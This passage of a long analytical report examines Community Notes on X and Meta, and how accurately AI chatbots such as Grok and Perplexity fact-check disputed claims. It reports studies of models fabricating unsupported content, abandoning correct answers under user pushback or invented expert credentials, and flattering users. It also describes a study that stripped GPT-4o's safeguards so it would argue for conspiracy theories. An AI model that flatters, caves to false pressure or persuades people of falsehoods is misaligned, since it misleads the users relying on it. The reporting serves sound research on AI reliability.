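According to Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Meta's version had put notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta has nevertheless announced an expansion to sixteen Latin American countries. The Oversight Board, Meta's own review body, had warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that expansion could be risky in repressive countries, during some elections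 and in crises.

### Does agreement between opponents track the truth?

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and the algorithm looks for agreement between opponents, so nothing in the system measures truth directly. Such agreement could still be good evidence of it. Suppose a note corrects a claim popular on the right. A typical left-wing rater would approve it 90% of the time if it is accurate and 60% if it isn't. A typical right-wing rater would approve it 30% of the time if it is accurate and 5% if it isn't. If they judge independently, both will approve 27% of accurate notes and 3% of inaccurate ones. Joint approval is therefore nine times as likely for an accurate note as for an inaccurate one. A lack of joint approval is much weaker evidence against a note, because most accurate notes don't get it either. It is only about 1.3 times as likely for an inaccurate note as for an accurate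 one.

The evidence fits this pattern quite well. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study in which reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate. But *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites a campaign group's finding that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never appeared. Nobody has a political reason to defend a scam, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams and impersonation reached the public, compared with 6.9% of notes about the 2024 US election.

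DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes an extreme case. In June 2026, posts claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. Pratt had actually received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals, but an automated news feed had added the candidates' votes in two steps, a minute apart. County records showed this, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration called the claim false. Volunteers and AI systems wrote 60 notes on the posts, which had about 25 million views. Of these notes, 51 were accurate, but X displayed none of them, in nearly all cases because raters disagreed, not because there were too few ratings.

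So readers can put some trust in a note they see, but they can conclude almost nothing from its absence. As a rough estimate based on AFP's figures, if 20.5% of misleading posts on X received a note and accurate posts never did, an accurate post would be only about 1.26 times as likely as a misleading one to have no note.

Agreement across politics also does not protect against mistakes both sides share. The public's most popular answers in the "Identify the Expert" experiment were mostly wrong, and a politically balanced crowd might have made the same errors. Crowds do better on other material. Jennifer Allen and colleagues found in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021) that small, politically balanced groups rating 207 news articles agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports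 that crowds are much better at separating clearly true statements from clearly false ones than at judging statements in between, which are hard for professionals too.

X could show more notes by loosening its standard for publication, but this could make the system easier to manipulate. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if its ratings are stronger in every respect than those of at least five notes X has already shown. On notes from late 2025 to August 2026, the rule added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had shown. Randomly chosen raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's own system had published, though less than X's notes overall. But with the rule added to X's system, five established accounts acting together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. The rule also requires support from both sides, so it wouldn't publish a note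 that one side rejects.

Politics may not be the only divide that matters for vaccines. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings, placing each rater and note on two scales of viewpoint instead of one. The first scale was left against right. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, was largely independent of the first. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. They acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

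Conservatives and liberals who trust health agencies might both approve a note that cites the WHO on vaccines and autism, while conservatives and liberals who distrust those agencies reject it. X could change the formula to count agreement across this divide as well as the political one, but the note would then be harder to publish because it would need approval from people who reject its source. If X ignored the divide over trust, it would publish more such notes, but the people who most doubted them would have a reason to say that nobody had asked for their agreement.

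## How well AI systems judge disputed claims

Few misleading posts on X ever get a visible Community Note, so many users instead ask Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly when tagged. Wack and Warren studied a sample of requests such as "is this true?" from January and February 2026. Grok typically replied within a minute. X displayed a Community Note on only 3.3% of the posts users asked about, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, which a displayed note never does. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true.

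### How a chatbot checks a claim

Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. A chatbot can answer from what its model learned in training. To check a recent claim, though, it usually has to interpret the claim, search for evidence, select some of the results and draft a verdict, and errors can enter at every step.

A chatbot may misread the claim it is checking. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a system that writes Community Notes. Critical raters called its notes unnecessary more often than human-written ones (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because it had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

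An AI system that searches for evidence may find nothing reliable, especially if the news is only a few hours old. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok in June 2025, when people were sharing AI-generated depictions of strikes and recycled war footage. People who search for themselves face the same lack of reliable information.

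Badly chosen sources can make an AI system less accurate than it would be with no sources. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on the same 63 claims with and without evidence. The model classified 81.0% correctly from the claim alone and 87.3% with the right evidence, but only 38.1% with passages retrieved by a simple word-matching search. The right evidence added just four correct answers, so the experiment shows the harm from bad evidence much more clearly than the benefit of good evidence. The model may also have learned some of the answers from published fact-checks during training, in which case 81.0% overstates how well it would judge new claims without evidence.

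Finally, a model may add things its sources don't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from 22 October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported material 6.5% to 19.2% of the time, even when given the source document. The rate for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was 5.6%, so newer models don't always do better. By November 2026, a public database listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content.

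### Grok and Perplexity compared with fact-checkers

X users can also tag Perplexity, an AI search tool, to fact-check posts. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply.

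The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, instead of through X, matched the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly below 64.0%.

Renault and his co-authors have since revised the paper. According to Wack and Warren, the 59.3% agreement between professionals mentioned earlier comes from the September 2026 version. On the same posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The gap between Grok and the professionals had almost disappeared, though the two tests may not have used the same version of Grok.

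Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Yet both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This agreement is some evidence that neither bot simply flatters its users, but weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes.

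### Why agreement isn't the same as accuracy

A chatbot that agrees with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time isn't necessarily right 54.5% of the time. Fact-checkers who disagree with one another can't all be right, so even a perfect chatbot would sometimes disagree with them. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, that all fact-checkers are equally accurate, and that everyone's errors are independent. Two fact-checkers who agree 64% of the time would then each be right about 76% of the time, so a chatbot that was always right would match each of them only about 76% of the time. A chatbot that matched them 54.5% of the time would be right about 59% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the real ratings weren't simply true or false.

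A chatbot can also score well because of how fact-checkers choose claims. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true", so a program that always answered "not true" would match 92% of them. If Grok's own verdicts are roughly right, the same program would be wrong on about half of the posts that people ask Grok to check.

A correct verdict can rest on poor reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on ten recent false claims, most of which the models identified as false. But GPT-5's reasoning resembled that of human fact-checkers in 64.7% of cases, Claude's in 27.8% and Qwen's in 11.8%. Reasoning differently from fact-checkers isn't necessarily bad, and ten claims is a tiny sample. Still, a model that reaches the right verdict by luck or memory is likely to do worse on an unfamiliar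 claim.

Researchers also need an answer key to score a chatbot's accuracy. They can test whether it knows how many votes a candidate received, but they can't score it in the same way on whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, because 73 teams of specialists reached conflicting answers. Published accuracy figures therefore mostly cover settled claims, which are easier than many of the claims people argue about.

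### How much curated evidence helps

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. The models came out between July 2024 and March 2025:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a search version of each, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini
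- four versions of Google's Gemini 2.0
- three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2
- DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The researchers used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives all six ratings equal weight, so a model can't do well by calling everything false. Standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 when they relied on their training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored just 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score from about 0.27 to about 0.77, but the Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited anything.

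The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 without any web search. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by their reasoning.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database search put the matching article among the top six results 98% of the time, so a model mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating. Copying may also explain some of the gain from web search, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The experiment shows that a good database can help even an old model repeat fact-checkers' conclusions reliably, which is useful because people often repeat already-checked claims. It doesn't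 show how well the models would judge a new claim from good evidence.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that nearly 99% of the sources the search models cited had a good credibility rating, although the sources leaned left overall. The rating applies to a whole website, so it may not reflect a change to a single page. The CDC's website was among those the GPT models cited most often. Citing it on vaccines and autism was sensible until November 2025, when officials rewrote its page on the subject.

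### Tests from the second half of 2026

Newer models do very well on some kinds of claim. *SciTrue* (September 2026) describes a system that combines several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to check scientific claims against evidence. It scored 96.2% on the development set, where claims were graded only in pairs, and came first or tied for first in all four categories of the official test. The test supplied the evidence, so little can be inferred about how well the system searches.

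Chatbots also did well against state propaganda. In August, Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

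AI systems have more trouble with questions whose answers vary by place or change over time. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (September 2026) assessed chatbots' answers to questions about voting.

| Model | Answers that were accurate, specific and complete |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
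| Muse Spark | 61% |

About 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. Muse Spark, for example, twice put Election Day on 4 November 2026, a day late. Another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline, so the lower scores don't mean a third of the answers were false.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found similar weaknesses when its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and other false claims even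 after the charity had published its checks.

### Community Notes written by AI

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's system wrote 1,614 notes on X. It used one model, Grok-4-fast, to search for evidence and another, GPT-5-mini, to decide whether a post needed a note and then write it. The researchers compared the system's notes with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covered 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026.

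The two studies seem to disagree about whether X displays AI notes more often than human ones.

| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | AI notes displayed, of those with a final decision | Human notes displayed, of those with a final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.07% | 18.02% | about 92% | about 81% |
| Purnell | 18.0% | 8.9% | 88.8% | 68.5% |

Much of the conflict between Purnell's results and Li and Bakker's probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers can propose notes only on posts that enough users have flagged. X displayed human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's test about twice as often as human notes in general. Purnell compared AI notes on flagged posts with human notes on all kinds of posts, which probably favoured the AI writers. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI notes usually arrived later than the human notes and received fewer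 ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51), which lowers a note's score under X's formula. Their results also come from a single system.

AI notes did better in both studies among notes on which raters reached a decision. This comparison leaves out most notes, including those that divided raters politically, so it can't show how often an AI note would persuade both sides. But Li and Bakker also looked at individual ratings and found that people across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more favourably. The advantage was largest among centrists, at about ten percentage points, and smaller on the right.

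Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language, but not that they were more accurate. Among ratings that were at least partly negative, raters marked 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI notes had their largest advantage on health, medicine and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and little or none on AI-generated images and videos.

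AI notes still depend on human raters, who may be losing interest. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared participation in Community Notes after Grok's launch on X with the trend over the previous three months. Fewer people contributed than that trend implied, and they wrote and rated fewer notes. Other changes at X could explain this. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that a request to Grok about a post didn't predict whether people would later try to correct the post with a note.

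### Claims of expertise and objections from users

Language models can give too much weight to an expert's title. In *Who Endorsed It?* (January 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added a line attributing one answer to a person, and varied the person's rank and whether the answer was right.

In general, the higher the rank of the person said to support a wrong answer, the more often the models followed it. A small DeepSeek model, for example, got 54% of one set of medical questions right on its own. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a wrong answer was attributed to a first-year medical student, but by 36 points, to 19%, when it was attributed to a board-certified physician. The model also became more confident. When the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose to 92%.

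It is sensible to trust a physician more than a student about medicine, but any user can claim that a physician agrees with them, and an AI model has no way to check. A user who invents a credential could therefore get more support for a false claim than one who admits to having none.

The results may not apply to the best chatbots, since the researchers tested only small and medium-sized models. They also read each model's preferred option directly, so even the reasoning models had no chance to work through the problem in writing and detect the expert's error.

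Users can also put pressure on a model without claiming any expertise. In a September 2026 study, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues challenged the answers of 14 models with objections such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim 0.8% of the time, compared with 40% for an older, much smaller DeepSeek model.

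A model's tone was a poor guide to whether it had changed its answer. The replies apologised to users, praised them or otherwise validated them 85% of the time, but most of those with an explicit apology still kept the original claim. The researchers' categories don't record whether the original answer was right, so they treat defending a mistake the same as defending a correct answer.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

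AI systems can also change what people believe. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds over three rounds, while others discussed an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

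People may have changed their minds because of the evidence, or because they saw the AI as an authority. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the effect largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts or evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations were about equally persuasive in both groups. People might defer equally to an AI and a human expert, so this result alone doesn't rule out deference, but together the two experiments suggest that people changed their minds mainly because of the evidence.

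Good evidence from an AI system can still be less persuasive if the system has a bad reputation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The conversations corrected fewer misconceptions when participants had first read that ChatGPT was politically biased. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when the researchers revealed which system had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity.

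People can also find an AI system persuasive when it is wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an early experiment with ChatGPT, found that people became less likely to believe true headlines that the system had mislabelled as false. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues removed the safeguards from GPT-4o and told it to argue for conspiracy theories. It increased belief in them about as much as it reduced belief when told to argue against them.

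Someone who finds a chatbot convincing still needs to check its evidence, and Grok's replies on X often make this difficult. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of the replies named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

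## What an AI system should say when evidence, specialists and officials conflict

If someone asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, it will probably find the Danish registry studies, the WHO committee's conclusion and the CDC page that contradicts them. It may interpret all three correctly and still need a policy for turning them into an answer. Accuracy tests can't supply that policy, because researchers have to decide what the right answer is before they can score the chatbot's answers. Designers have at least four options: the system can repeat what official bodies say, report what most specialists think, weigh the evidence and give its own verdict, or describe the range of views in proportion to their support.

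Wikipedia's editors have followed a version of the last policy for more than twenty years. Under their neutrality rule, they are supposed to represent all the significant views in reliable published sources, giving each "due weight", meaning weight in proportion to its prominence in those sources. It doesn't matter how many editors or members of the public hold a view. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, suggested a rough test in 2003. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, she should easily be able to name prominent supporters. If hardly anyone holds it, it usually doesn't belong in the article. Editors are also not supposed to present uncontested facts as somebody's opinion.

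### Two questions under four policies

| Policy | Do vaccines cause autism? | Does immigration lower support for welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat official bodies | In the US, "studies have not ruled it out". In most other countries, no. | Usually no answer, because few agencies have a position. |
| Report expert consensus | No. Specialists overwhelmingly agree. | Researchers haven't reached agreement. |
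| Give the system's own verdict | No. The evidence on MMR is very strong, and the evidence on some infant vaccines is less direct. | Whatever the system's own analysis suggests, perhaps "not much". |
| Report the spread of views | Nearly all specialists say no, though US health officials dispute this. | Most analyses find no clear effect, some find a negative one and fewer find a positive one. |

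Repeating what official bodies say works well for facts that officials create, such as the date of an election or the vaccines a school requires, but badly for biology. Under this policy, a chatbot would have told Americans on 18 November 2025 that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, and two days later that this claim was not evidence-based, although the research had not changed. The policy also gives no guidance when official bodies disagree. If a designer handled this by following each user's government, a family that moved from Seattle to Vancouver would get a different answer about a vaccine their child had already received.

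A system that reports the expert consensus avoids these problems and gets the vaccine question right. But it may not explain why the specialists agree, or mention that they have more direct evidence about some vaccines than others. A parent who later read about those gaps on the CDC's website might conclude that the system had hidden them. There is no consensus on the immigration question, and a system that always looked for one might create a false impression of agreement. It could truthfully say that most of the 73 teams' conclusions rejected the hypothesis, even though some of those teams had found only inconclusive results.

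A system that weighs the evidence itself can be more informative. It can explain how large an effect of MMR the Danish data rule out, and take account of a new study before any committee has reviewed it. But users usually can't tell how well it has weighed the evidence. On immigration, it would in effect be a seventy-fourth team analysing the same data. AI agents assigned political views have produced significant results in both directions from those data, so the system's conclusion might depend on choices that neither the user nor the designer saw.

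An AI system that reports views in proportion to their support has to decide whose support counts. More than a third of American parents think that MMR definitely or probably causes autism, and a chatbot that gave their view a third of the answer would badly mislead people. Wikipedia's editors avoid this problem by counting only reliable sources. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and until November 2025 almost anyone's list would have included the CDC's website. Proportional reporting works best for the immigration question, because the spread of results is the main thing researchers have learned from the 73 teams.

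A designer could combine the policies. A good answer to a parent asking about vaccines and autism would say that large studies have found no link, that specialists agree because of these studies, and that the evidence is most direct for MMR. It would then mention that US health officials dispute this, without presenting their position as one side of a scientific debate. An answer about immigration would start with the disagreement among analysts and explain why the data can be analysed in so many ways. The system could also run hundreds of reasonable analyses and show the user the whole range of results.

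Current models tend to treat requests for advice, such as whether to vaccinate a child, differently from factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. When Alnasser and colleagues had simulated users object to models' answers, the models referred the users to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice, but in only 6% of replies to factual questions of all kinds. This difference makes some sense, because a doctor may have information about the child that the model lacks. But "ask your doctor" is a poor reply to someone who only wants to know what the studies found.

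### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. Under the heading of honesty and transparency, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity remains a strong default, 林 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one they want. So a parent who seems suspicious of vaccines should get the same answer as a paediatrician who asks the same neutral question.

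The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was close to Wikipedia's rule, since it instructed the model to give perspectives attention in proportion to their support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This is a weakness for contested facts, because an example about the 73 teams might help a model much more than one about the Earth being round.

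Mowshowitz also quotes a warning in the new Spec that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The warning is about people's wishes and society's choices, so a model can still contradict a user about the facts. For example, a chatbot can tell a mother that she is wrong about MMR and still leave the decision about her child to her.

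Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The constitution asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral language and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, but says this doesn't justify false balance. The reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly even if some people won't like it. Under this approach, Claude would answer the vaccine question plainly and present the competing views on immigration.

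In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the AI models the US government buys. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Agencies must also ask vendors for documents describing the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

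The two principles can conflict. The order's examples of ideology include unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study empirically, so a model that accurately reported their findings might satisfy the first principle and seem to break the second. The order doesn't specify who decides when information is "incomplete or contradictory", which leaves the decision largely to the agency that holds the contract. If Kennedy's department bought a chatbot that flatly denied a link between vaccines and autism, officials there could complain that it hadn't acknowledged uncertainty. The vendor could reply that the evidence on every topic has some gaps, and that a model that stressed them only for vaccines wouldn't be neutral.

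None of these documents requires a model simply to repeat what official bodies say, and none defines how much evidence makes a question settled. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules and train their models to follow them, but the model has to apply those rules in each conversation. Under the executive order, officials can object afterwards and end the contract. Wikipedia's editors make the same kind of judgement in public. They argue on a page attached to each article and keep nearly all earlier versions, so a reader can usually find out who changed a sentence and why. Someone whose chatbot gives a new answer about vaccines usually can't tell whether the evidence, the search results or the training has changed.

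### Should people defer to an AI system?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities in a functional sense. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise his case, users relate to these systems much as laypeople relate to experts. Users know less than the system, can't see how it reaches its answers and defer to it anyway. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, largely agrees and thinks an authority needs neither beliefs nor an intention to communicate. For Lange, it matters more that some systems make fewer mistakes than human specialists, for example in reading medical images.

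Lange's point about mistakes seems to matter most, because Gall's patients also knew less than he did and deferred to him, yet he was no authority on personality. A functional definition is still useful because it lets people discuss whether to believe a chatbot without first settling whether it has a mind. It also makes authority depend on the question. The same system might be an authority on drug interactions for nearly everyone, but not on immigration research for anyone who had read the 73 teams' results.

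"AI preemptionism" is the view that when an AI system is an authority on a subject, its answer should replace the user's own reasons, as an expert's judgement should on the preemption view. The track-record argument also applies to AI systems. Lange adds that AI systems don't get tired and that some aren't subject to the social and financial pressures on human experts, though language models have biases of their own. For example, the order of the options can affect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

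He nevertheless rejects the view, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption apply with extra force to AI:

- A successful system can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't.
- People can get trapped with a bad authority, and an AI system may also control what else they see. It may not show the hesitation or incoherence that would expose a bad human expert.
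- Users who give up their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered no longer has any medical basis for her belief.

These objections are more convincing for a system that outputs only a diagnosis than for a chatbot that can explain its answer and link to studies. Some of a chatbot's failures are also easier to detect than a person's, because a user can ask it the same question ten times in separate conversations, and few doctors would agree to that. If the answers contradict each other, at least some are wrong, but consistent answers may all be wrong too, so this test can't show that a chatbot is reliable.

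Lange's alternative is a total evidence view with a strong default in favour of deferring. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
3. A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

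Otherwise, she should defer. The immigration question meets the first condition, since nobody has an answer key for validating a system on it. The vaccine question is harder to classify. The CDC disagrees with a chatbot that says there is no link, but since the CDC changed its page, it is no longer a similarly reliable source on this subject. A neighbour's story about her son isn't new to researchers either. A parent who can work this out will defer to the chatbot. But one who still trusts the CDC will think the third condition applies, so she needs a way to judge authorities before Lange's rule can help her.

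A defender of preemption could reasonably reply that Lange's conditions mostly resemble exceptions Grundmann already accepts, such as a layperson having evidence that the expert lacks. When no exception applies, his rule is that the user should defer to the chatbot, without adding her own reading of the Danish study to its answer. So a preemptionist could accept all four conditions as tests of whether the system is an authority, and still hold that if the system passes, its answer replaces her reasons.

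In practice the two views are very close here, but they differ about what to do when the user's own reasoning agrees with the system's. On the total evidence view, that agreement can raise her confidence a little, as long as she didn't get her reasons from the system. Lange also expects his view to preserve human skills, because doctors who have to look for exceptions must keep practising medicine. That is a good argument about how hospitals should organise their work, but it doesn't show that a doctor who overrules a better system today will make fewer mistakes. He concedes that few current systems meet his standard for an authority, and says that narrow medical imaging systems with proper clinical testing come closest.

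### What would make trust warranted

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes three properties an AI system would need to deserve trust as a source of knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and behaviour that resembles intellectual virtue.

They think a competent system should be able to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation. It should also be able to explain why a debate exists, for instance because data are missing or people interpret them differently, which the immigration question tests. It should recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe rejects it, which the vaccine question tests. It also has to adapt when the world changes. For example, a model that learned in training to trust the CDC on vaccines needs to detect that the page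 has changed and work out why.

A system is falsifiable, in their sense, if people can find out where it went wrong. It should be able to describe the evidence behind its answer, the tools it used, how it chose its sources and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state what would change its conclusion. For example, it could tell a parent that its answer would be in serious doubt if a large study found that children who had more infant vaccines developed autism more often, after allowing for other differences between families. CDC officials have not said what result would satisfy them, so a chatbot that stated what would change its conclusion would be easier to argue with than the agency.

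Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models display may be plausible but not how they actually reached their answers. Research on how a model's internal computations produce its answers might eventually let auditors check this, but it may not work for the largest models. People also sometimes trust a system more merely because it has given an explanation.

Virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and a readiness to revise mistaken beliefs. It is probably the weakest of the three grounds for trust, because developers can train a model to sound humble. To find out whether a system's stated doubts are informative, someone has to check whether it is wrong more often when it states them.

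### Why mathematics is easier

Mathematicians can use software to check a proof, so they can accept the result without trusting whoever produced it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on huge computer calculations, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in a formal language so that software could check every step, and finished in 2014.

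In proof assistants such as Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a mathematician who distrusts the company that built the system can run the kernel on her own computer. She doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the company, but she does have to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement means what the company says it means.

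No one can prove from axioms that a vaccine is harmless. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source or that a confidence interval follows from the data, but not that Danish psychiatrists recorded their diagnoses correctly or that the researchers chose a sensible comparison. Shown sources, published track records and stated confidence are evidence that could do part of what a proof checker does in mathematics.

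When an AI system cites its sources, users can check its answer one source at a time. Suppose a system misdescribes one source in ten. Someone who checks five sources has a 41% chance of finding an error, and would have to check 22 to have a 90% chance. Few people will check that many. But if a hundred users check one source each, at least one will almost certainly find an error, so developers should give users a public place to report errors. Even if every citation is accurate, the system may have chosen its sources unfairly.

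A published track record could reveal a bias in that choice. Scores on old fact-checks are of limited use because the answers may have been in the model's training data. It would be better to record systems' predictions about things nobody knows yet, such as how many measles cases a state will have next year or whether a replication will succeed, and then publish all the results. This would work for some claims in the vaccine dispute. For immigration, a system could at least predict how support for welfare will change in the next round of the international survey, though a correct prediction wouldn't establish what caused the change.

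A system's stated confidence is useful only alongside a record of how often its answers at that confidence were right, because a system can easily print "95%" beside an answer. The record has to include many answers. In 20 answers labelled "95%", the expected number of errors is one for a calibrated system and two for a system that is really right 90% of the time, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. The record also has to cover similar questions, since a system may be well calibrated about election dates and overconfident about social science.

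### When everyone asks the same few systems

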